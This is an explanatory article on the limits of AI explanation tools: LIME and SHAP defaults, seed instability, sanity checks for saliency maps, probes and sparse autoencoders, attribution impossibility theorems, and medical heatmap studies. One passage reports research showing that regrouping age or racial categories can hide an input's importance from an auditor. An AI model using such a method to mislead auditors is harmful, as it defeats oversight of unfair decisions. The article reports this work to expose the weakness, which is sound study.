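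LIME fits its formula to thousands of varied cases, giving the most weight to those closest to the original. The neighbourhood width controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the LIME source file, sets the default width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 3 for a model with 16 inputs. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME, defaults to 25 regardless of the number of inputs.

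LIME's standard weight is exp(−*d*²/2*w*²), where *d* is the distance and *w* the width. With 16 inputs, a varied case at a distance of 6 gets a weight of 0.14 under LIME's own default and 0.97 under DIANNA's. The explanation produced with LIME's default describes the model's behaviour near the applicant, while the one produced with DIANNA's comes close to describing its average behaviour over all the varied cases. A chart would label both as LIME explanations. The version of LIME distributed by the R Project differs again, because it uses a different distance measure by default.

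LIME's tutorial on nbviewer also sorts each numerical input into quarters. Incomes of 12 and 30 might then both count only as "in the lowest quarter".

Analysts often group values into ranges before they use an explanation tool, and this can change the explanation a lot. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important input, with a score of 0.99. The researchers then divided the ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model stayed the same, but the score for age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth.

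In other tests, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on grouped ages, and age fell by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. The dataset has only eight inputs, but the ranking had more than 20 places because the researchers had split each categorical input into a separate column for each category. A model trained on broad age bands has less information about age, so part of this shift may be a real change in what the model does.

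Regrouping ages or racial categories changes a model's inputs even when the model stays fixed. Hwang and colleagues searched for age ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible to an auditor, while the scores still added up to the original decision for most people. With two age ranges, the scores implied the opposite decision for 11.4% of people in the income data, which an auditor could notice by comparing the explanation with the original decision. But merging racial categories left at least 98% of explanations consistent with the original decisions, and in data on public health insurance, combining Black and White people into one category reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero.

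### When another run gives another answer

Kernel SHAP, SHAP's tool for explaining any kind of model, evaluates only a sample of the possible combinations of inputs when there are many inputs. By default, it evaluates up to 2,048 combinations, plus two for each input. That is enough to cover all 1,024 combinations for a model with ten inputs, but only 2,088 of more than a million for a model with 20.

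The reference group may also be a sample, because SHAP's standard tool for hiding inputs keeps at most 100 rows of a large table by default. Its documentation describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as normally reasonable, although with a single row the result is a comparison with one person.

Random draws depend on a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. SHAP's main interface and LIME both leave the seed unset by default, so two runs can give different scores. But when SHAP cuts a large table to 100 rows, it always uses a seed of zero. Someone who reruns the code to check the result gets the same 100 rows and may conclude that the explanation is stable, though a different 100 rows could have produced a different ranking. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the software has logged a message when it cuts the data since May 2026, but Python normally hides messages at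 that level.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the scores vary when the seed changes. They explained each prediction five times, with a different seed and 100 reference rows each time, and compared every pair of runs. The most striking result came from a neural network trained to predict which of 45,000 borrowers would fall seriously behind on their payments. For the same model and borrower, the two runs disagreed about the most important input in 42.9% of comparisons. This model had ten inputs and the software could try every combination, so the variation presumably came from the choice of reference rows.

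The same type of network was much steadier on two smaller datasets, about German loans and diabetes, where the leading input kept its place in 96% to 97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when several inputs have similar scores. In the larger dataset, only 6.7% of the 45,000 borrowers had fallen behind, and many of the scores were small and so close together that a tiny change was enough to reorder them. The explanations had barely changed by the usual measure of distance between two sets of scores. Explanations could also be unstable when the prediction was confident.

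These figures don't apply directly to the tree-based models that many lenders use. Hwang and colleagues ran the same general-purpose tools on every model, including the trees, for which SHAP has a faster, exact algorithm. That algorithm removes the error caused by trying too few combinations, but when the user supplies reference data, the scores still depend on which rows that data contains.

More computing reduces this noise but can take a long time. One set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. For large datasets, SHAP's documentation suggests k-means, which condenses the data into a few representative cases. The resulting explanations varied little from run to run, but they often disagreed with those that used all the training data.

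To judge these disagreements, the researchers simulated pairs of slightly shuffled rankings and used the typical difference between them as a threshold. For a decision tree that predicted late payment, the top three inputs under k-means differed from the full-data result by more than this threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when using 100 randomly chosen rows. The condensed cases form a different reference group, so the stable scores measured something different from the full-data scores.

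Retraining a model can also change the scores. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at predicting default, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, the researchers ranked 79 inputs by the sum of their absolute SHAP scores.

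The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. The input that ranked last in all 100 marked payments eight months late in April, which applied to two accounts in the dataset. But an input recording whether a customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Agreement across the whole ranking was still 0.9775 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings. The overall figure is high despite the movement in the middle because the inputs at the top and bottom hardly moved.

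Lin and Wang conclude that lenders should be careful about giving customers an unstable input as a reason for refusal, because the law on credit denial requires specific reasons. But their rankings describe all the accounts together, and the reasons for one customer's score could be more or less stable. The instability also has a different cause from that in the repeated runs. Lin and Wang used 100 separate models, which may really have used the mid-ranked inputs differently, so more SHAP samples would not have made the rankings agree.

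### What a global ranking leaves out

SHAP summarises a whole model by averaging the size of each input's scores over all the cases, ignoring their signs, and ranking the inputs by that average. By default, the SHAP beeswarm chart uses this order and shows ten inputs. R Project's *sv_importance*, the manual for a charting function in R, describes the same average.

Averaging can rank inputs that matter a little to everyone above inputs that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose a past bankruptcy lowers the score of 2% of applicants by 1 and makes no difference to the rest, while the applicant's region moves every score up or down by 0.05. The average effect, ignoring direction, is 0.02 for bankruptcy and 0.05 for region, so region ranks higher, even though bankruptcy decides the outcome for the people who have one. The beeswarm tutorial notes this weakness and shows how to sort by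 each input's largest effect instead.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compares four ways of ranking inputs in a model that predicts income from the 1994 census. Capital gains ranked third by average score (0.73), well ahead of weekly working hours (0.43), but were among the three most important inputs for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by average score but second by range (the gap between an input's highest and lowest scores), because a few people had unusually large losses. An analyst who looked only at the average would have little reason to check whether those large losses were genuine or errors in the data.

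The researchers then showed seven people with experience of such tools the usual ranking alone, followed by all four rankings, for either the census model or one that predicts the risk of death. With the extra rankings, one participant traced the high position of capital gains to outliers. Another noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and suggested missing or mistyped values. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers intended, but one said it would be easy to skip the extra charts under time pressure.

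Tree libraries also have built-in importance measures, which a user can print without installing SHAP. Some count how often the trees split the data on an input, and others add up how much those splits improved the model's fit. A yes-or-no input can split a branch only once, while income can split it repeatedly at different amounts, so a count of splits tends to favour income. These measures include the two that Lundberg, Erion and Lee found inconsistent. None of the built-in measures shows whether an input raised or lowered a prediction or can explain a single case, so a user who switches from one of them to SHAP has changed the question again.

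Since version 0.47, Kernel SHAP has by default selected ten inputs for each explanation and divided all the credit among them. In a model with 30 inputs, the other 20 receive a score of zero. This default is easy to confuse with a chart's display limit, but showing more inputs on the chart won't reveal the missing scores because the software never calculated them. An auditor might see a zero for age and conclude that the model ignores age, when its effect was just too small to make the first ten. Earlier versions used a different selection rule, so the same code can give different scores after a software update.

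### Do people change the defaults?

The best direct evidence comes from Okeson and colleagues, who interviewed ten experienced users before comparing rankings. All ten used the default ranking by average score somewhere in their work, although they knew some of its weaknesses. One called it a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things" but thought it could at least show whether a model relied on reasonable inputs.

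This is weak evidence that people leave defaults alone. Only ten people took part, and the researchers found some of them through blog posts or code they had written about the tools, so they were hardly typical users. The ten also described more than forty strategies, including checking scatter plots for outliers and asking experts about odd results, so those who used the default ranking did not necessarily rely on it alone. The interviews also provide little evidence of how often people change the reference group, the units, the neighbourhood width or the seed, and direct evidence on those settings is hard to find. Respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey often chose a method for convenience. It is plausible that many also accept its default settings, but the survey did not establish that they do.

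AutoGluon, a tool that builds models automatically, can run SHAP for its users and uses a reference sample of 100 rows by default. Those users might never open SHAP's documentation, and would have no reason to suspect that a different 100 rows could have ranked another input first.

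## Do the tools give an explanation when there is nothing to explain?

Even with sensible settings, a tool can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with what the model learned. A sanity check can catch this. The analyst runs the tool on the trained model, then runs it with the same data and settings on a null model, which lacks whatever the tool is supposed to find. A common choice is a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the two explanations look much the same, the analyst has little reason to think the first one reflects what the trained model learned.

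### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to networks that recognise objects, handwritten digits and items of clothing. In one version, weight randomisation, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. In the other, label randomisation, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn.

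They illustrate label randomisation with CT scans. If a saliency map stays the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the output responds to a small change in the pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | How strongly late-layer image patterns in that region affect the output | Passed |
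| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The Grad-CAM score times the Guided Backprop score | Failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The response times the pixel's value, or times its difference from a baseline | Mixed |

Guided Grad-CAM failed even though Grad-CAM passed. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to the coarse Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map, which hardly changes when the network does. So a user who has read that Grad-CAM passed can't assume that a sharper version with a similar name also passes.

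The mixed results depended on how the researchers drew the map. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the scrambling began. But many saliency maps show only the size of each score, and on those maps the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling. Both methods in the last row multiply by the image, so the image stays visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

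Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. Edges in a photograph tend to fall on the object, which is also the part of the image people expect a good model to use. Someone who judges a map by whether it highlights the right object could therefore accept an edge detector's output as an explanation of the model.

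### When the check itself misleads

A tool can also fail the check unfairly, because a trained network and a random one may respond to the same part of an image. A picture of a handwritten digit contains little else, so accurate maps of both networks could highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backprop, which had failed in 2018, passed this test by highlighting both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

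Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the check may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods, since Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed on the new tasks.

Researchers often score this check by measuring how similar the maps are before and after scrambling the model's weights, and lower similarity counts as better. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method that draws random static would score extremely well, because two patches of static have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

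Binder and colleagues also object to scrambling a network's layers from the output backwards. Suppose the early layers discard information about the surface of a lake. The later layers never receive it, so they can't respond to the lake whether or not they are scrambled, and an accurate map should leave the lake dark in both cases. This objection applies to partly scrambled networks, but it is weaker against a comparison with a completely random network, which has no trained early layers.

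They got a different ranking of the methods in their own experiments, where they blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how much the prediction changed. This tests faithfulness more directly. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Both groups of critics still accept that an explanation should depend on the model it explains. But when a tool fails the check, somebody has to consider whether the scrambled network really relies on the same pixels.

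### What a probe can read from a random network

In an invented example, a company trains a probe on a language model's internal activity to tell complaints from other customer emails. Half the emails are complaints, so guessing gets 50% right, but the probe gets 78%. The company then replaces the model's weights with random ones, trains a new probe in the same way and gets 71%. The new probe is 21 points above chance without any training of the language model, so that training accounts for only 7 of the first probe's 28 points.

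A random network can do this well because it still turns different words into different numbers. "Refund" and "thanks" reach the middle layers in scrambled form, but the probe can learn from its own training examples which patterns go with complaints. The 78% still correctly measures how well someone could pick out the complaints from the network's activity, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned to recognise complaints.

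A probe can also score highly because of its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on a meaningless control task as well as a real one. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using the internal activity of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The probe has to memorise these labels word by word because no rule of language predicts them. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

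| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the nonsense labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the probe to 10 units barely lowered that accuracy and made memorising much harder. Hewitt and Liang concluded that common default settings gave probes far more capacity than they needed.

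They also found a case where comparing with an untrained network would mislead. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, which suggests that training added almost nothing. But on the control task, the probe scored about 65% with ELMo and 76% with the untrained network. Individual words were harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so the probe must have reached a similar accuracy by relying more on something else ELMo had learned. Likewise, the 7 points in the email example measure how much training improved accuracy, and training could have changed what the network represents by more than that.

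Control tasks assume that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

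A good control allows the same shortcut that the real probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Shuffling labels across positions would have also removed the link between label and position, so the comparison could not have shown whether the real probes were relying on position.

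### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared, by chance, to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem and proposes a statistical test against null models.

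An analyst using this test gives the network random weights *B* times, runs the whole analysis each time, and counts how often a random network scores at least as well as the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks scoring at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If the company in the email example makes 20 random copies and none reaches 78%, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy reaches 78%, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the company can no longer rule out luck.

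The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. They first trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences and BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, and a test with more sentences might have confirmed it, so the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

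For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the input and remains after passing through random layers, so the comparison measures only what the later computation adds.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small open language model. This time the null model kept its learned word representations, and only the layers above them had random weights. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. That figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. By the final layers the trained model was ahead by about 25 standard deviations, so the difference was real, though modest compared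 with what the word representations alone accounted for. Using a completely random network would have been a different test, because it would also have removed the knowledge in the word representations.

Null models catch only some mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four types of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
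| Estimation error | Chance variation looks like a finding | An analyst tests hundreds of correlations and reports the few that pass |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A straight-line formula stands in for a model that curves sharply |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two parts of a network can each do the job alone |
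| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analyst measures one thing and reports another | A probe can read a patient's sex, and the report says that the diagnosis depends on it |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. The researchers consider non-identifiability, where more than one explanation fits the same data, the deeper problem. They illustrate it with a network in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An analyst who switches off B sees no change and concludes that only A matters. Another who switches off A concludes that only B matters. More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, but a different experiment will. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, so B can't be the only component that matters. The same experiment on B rules out the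 claim that only A matters.

The researchers recommend six steps for reporting a result. Applied to the email probe, they would look like this:

1. Define the target: how accurately a linear probe on one layer separates complaints from other emails, for this company's mail.
2. Report how much the explanation leaves out. The probe is wrong about 22% of the emails.
3. Consider whether another explanation fits as well. The probe may be detecting angry language instead of complaints.
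4. Give the uncertainty, by repeating the analysis with other samples and seeds.
5. Name the null models and report their scores, here 71% for random weights.
6. State the scope of the claim. The result concerns what is decodable, and the company hasn't tested whether the model uses it.

Most of this takes little compute, since several kinds of null model need no retraining and at most one extra pass through the network. The researchers exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to find ideas for later testing. This is reasonable, but a reader outside the research group may not be able to tell an exploratory chart from a tested one unless the report labels it.

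### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by randomizing either the language model or parts of the SAE itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study in which SAEs produced apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at random values.

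One experiment tested SAEs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, so that the features they found could be checked. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, which would normally pass for a good result, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones, so an SAE may be a poor tool for finding a rare behaviour.

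Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models. In one baseline, they froze the directions that represent the features. In another, they froze the part that decides when each feature is active. In a third, they kept the directions close to random starting points.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the activity it rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
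| How well a feature's label predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model works with. However, the baselines were only partly random, because each one still let the SAE train its other parts. The "soft-frozen" baseline, which kept directions near their starting points, also had more freedom than its name suggests. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction of length 1 could still have a learned component of length up to 0.6, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results are stronger evidence against the measures than against SAEs.

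In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the measures using a different method. He audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Two of them, which remove features and measure the effect on probes, could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. Chanin also compared four similar SAEs, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measured only how well an SAE rebuilds the activity. On several of the other measures, a different SAE scored best in each round of training.

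The most reliable test used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version. Its score changed by only about 0.2% when rerun on the same SAE, while the score of one of the feature-removal tests varied by 23%. Such noise also matters when interpreting the study of random parts. Chanin calculated that, for one version of the older concept test, two single runs must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable, and the gap in the table is 0.03. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different SAEs, but some of the apparent ties may have arisen because the tests were too imprecise to detect a difference.

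Some evidence is more favourable to SAEs. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, simple methods beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to make it write about a chosen topic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that this was partly because of how people chose and labelled the features. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches that also seemed able to affect the model's output. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common method of retraining a model with little compute. Simply asking the model to write about the topic still worked better.

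Forcing up the "baseball" feature made the model write about baseball, which is causal evidence. It supports the labels of the features that survived the selection, which used human-labelled data and a filter for steering ability. An evaluator who browses an SAE's automatically generated labels has neither safeguard. Steering also doesn't show what a feature does when nobody is forcing it up, which someone monitoring a model needs to know.

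### What a passed check leaves open

Passing a sanity check shows that a tool's output depends substantially on what it is meant to explain, but not that the output is faithful. SHAP's scores for the hospital patient in the earlier example would change if someone scrambled the model, but a reader could still mistake the scores for the effect of removing a sign.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an explanation faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal activity, and if training has prepared the model for such changes. The second condition guards against running a model on unrealistic inputs, a familiar problem with SHAP. Tests that use random weights can't check either condition. The team works at Guide Labs, which builds models to meet this standard, so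 they have an interest in showing that tools applied after training fall short, but the standard is still useful.

For one large family of attribution methods, there is a mathematical limit on what the scores can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference group:

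$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, the method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users often regard as advantages. The theorem shows that, for sufficiently flexible models, no way of reading scores from methods with both properties is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model responds when one input changes.

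An invented example with a single input shows why. Two lenders score applicants by income, in thousands of dollars, and use the same reference group of two people, with incomes of 10 and 50. Both models score those two people 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3, and score an applicant with an income of 30 at 0.5. The SHAP value for the applicant's income is therefore +0.2 at both lenders. But the first model's score peaks at an income of 35 and the second's at 25, so a small raise would help the applicant at the first lender and hurt at the second. The SHAP value doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the scores at 10, 30 and 50, while the effect of a small raise depends on the scores just above 30.

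The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference group lies outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that can bend in the gaps, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about every model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets and found that these methods could do badly on average too. They mention a published analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion that a score of zero doesn't generally support.

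Later theorems cover cases that this one leaves out. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a full ranking of strongly correlated inputs can't be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can use the inputs differently. Lin and Wang's retrained credit models showed this kind of instability.

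Bilodeau and colleagues also note that attribution works for linear models and that the plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The lender can learn whether a raise would help the applicant with an income of 30 by entering 31, 35 and 40 and reading the scores, without using a SHAP value.

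## What goes wrong in medicine?

People in medicine commonly misread attribution tools in two ways. They see a heatmap highlight diseased tissue and conclude that the model recognised the disease, or they read a ranking of SHAP values as a list of causes. They can check a heatmap against the image, but they need evidence about the patient's biology to check a claim about causes.

### How well heatmaps find the disease

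Saliency maps appeal to radiologists because they seem easy to check. If a model predicts fluid around a lung and the map is brightest at the base of that lung, the model appears to have used the right part of the image. Several teams have tested how often the maps highlight the right area by comparing them with areas experts had marked.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods. It measured how well each method's maps located the abnormality, whether they changed when the model's weights were scrambled, and how consistent they were across repeated training runs and different networks. Every method failed at least one test. In the scrambling test, five methods failed on a dataset for outlining abnormalities and two failed on a dataset for drawing boxes around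 them. All eight were also worse at finding the abnormality than networks trained to locate it. The paper recommends using those networks when doctors need the location.

Networks trained to locate abnormalities have an advantage over saliency maps because they learn from images on which someone has marked the abnormality. The classifier behind a saliency map usually learns only whether an abnormality is present. Still, a hospital that wants to locate disease has little reason to prefer saliency maps, which are less accurate.

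Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared the maps with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape. This is unsurprising because Grad-CAM draws coarse maps, but small abnormalities are also the ones a busy doctor could most use help finding. Grad-CAM's maps also tended to be less accurate when the model was less confident.

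Newer studies have found similar problems. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The researchers were promoting a rival design and used only one rater, but disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 150.

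When a saliency map disagrees with an expert, it is hard to tell whether the map misrepresents a model that does use the diseased area or accurately shows that the model uses something else. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a 2023 study of glaucoma, faced this problem. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly in the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. For images with glaucoma from the researchers' own dataset, most maps highlighted those parts too. On images from other sources, the agreement disappeared and the models became less accurate. The researchers suspect that the two changes are related, which would mean the maps partly reflected a real weakness in the models. But they also note that some saliency methods give an input too low a score once the model's output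 has levelled off.

A heatmap that highlights the area an expert would choose does not show that the model has recognised the disease. The edge detector in Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks often highlighted the right object without using a model. Even a faithful map shows only where the model found something useful, which can be something other than the disease in the same area. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest. A model trained on past X-rays could learn to recognise the tube. Its heatmap would highlight the correct side of the chest on those X-rays, but the model would miss new patients who had not yet been treated.

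### Finding a shortcut and ruling one out

Attribution tools have nevertheless exposed serious faults in medical models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the disease from chest X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes how DeGrave and colleagues examined some of these models using saliency maps and networks that generate altered images. They found that the models relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as lettering on the X-ray and the patient's position. The positive and negative images often came from different places, so anything that distinguished the places also helped to predict the label.

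The same paper describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The researchers had given it many variables from patients' records without selecting them first, and one of the strong predictors of death was a visit from a priest. The model could be accurate as long as priests kept visiting the dying. If visiting habits changed, its predictions could be wrong, and staff might act too late or treat people unnecessarily.

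Despite these successes, a clean set of heatmaps doesn't show that a model is sound. When a map highlights some lettering, the analyst can cover the lettering and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the analyst has found a fault, whether or not saliency maps are reliable in general. When a map shows nothing odd, the analyst has nothing to follow up, so the conclusion that the model has no shortcut depends entirely on how often the maps would have revealed one.

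Suppose a hospital group reviews 100 models, 30 of which rely on a shortcut, using heatmaps that reveal half of the shortcuts and never raise a false alarm. The review catches 15 bad models, so it is well worth doing. But 15 of the 85 models that look clean also rely on a shortcut, so a clean result lowers the chance of a shortcut from 30% to about 18%. If heatmaps revealed 90% of shortcuts, the chance would fall to about 4%.

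The hospital group would need to know which of these figures is closer to the truth. It could find out by training some models with deliberate shortcuts and counting how many of the shortcuts its reviewers noticed. In the nearest comparison in this field, Kaur and colleagues' exercise, data scientists noticed only a quarter of the faults planted in their data. A chest tube would also be harder to notice than a priest, because the reviewer hopes to see the chest highlighted.

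### Do explanations help doctors resist a bad model?

Some people defend heatmaps by arguing that a doctor can use them to catch a model's mistakes one patient at a time. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

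To set a baseline, each participant first assessed two patients without AI. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one, according to Physician's Weekly. The study randomly assigned 226 participants to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive no explanations, The Hospitalist reported.

The standard model's predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning. That figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop.

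The explanations for the biased models made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to correct for the bias, a doctor had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, suspect that the model was using age as a stand-in for disease, and then give its prediction less weight. A one-sentence warning could have told doctors directly that the model performed badly for patients over 80.

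A later experiment, published in *Radiology* by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), found that the form of an explanation affects how readily doctors accept advice. It tested 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each assessed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two. Half the experiment explained the advice with boxes drawn around the important parts of the X-ray, and the other half with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

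| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

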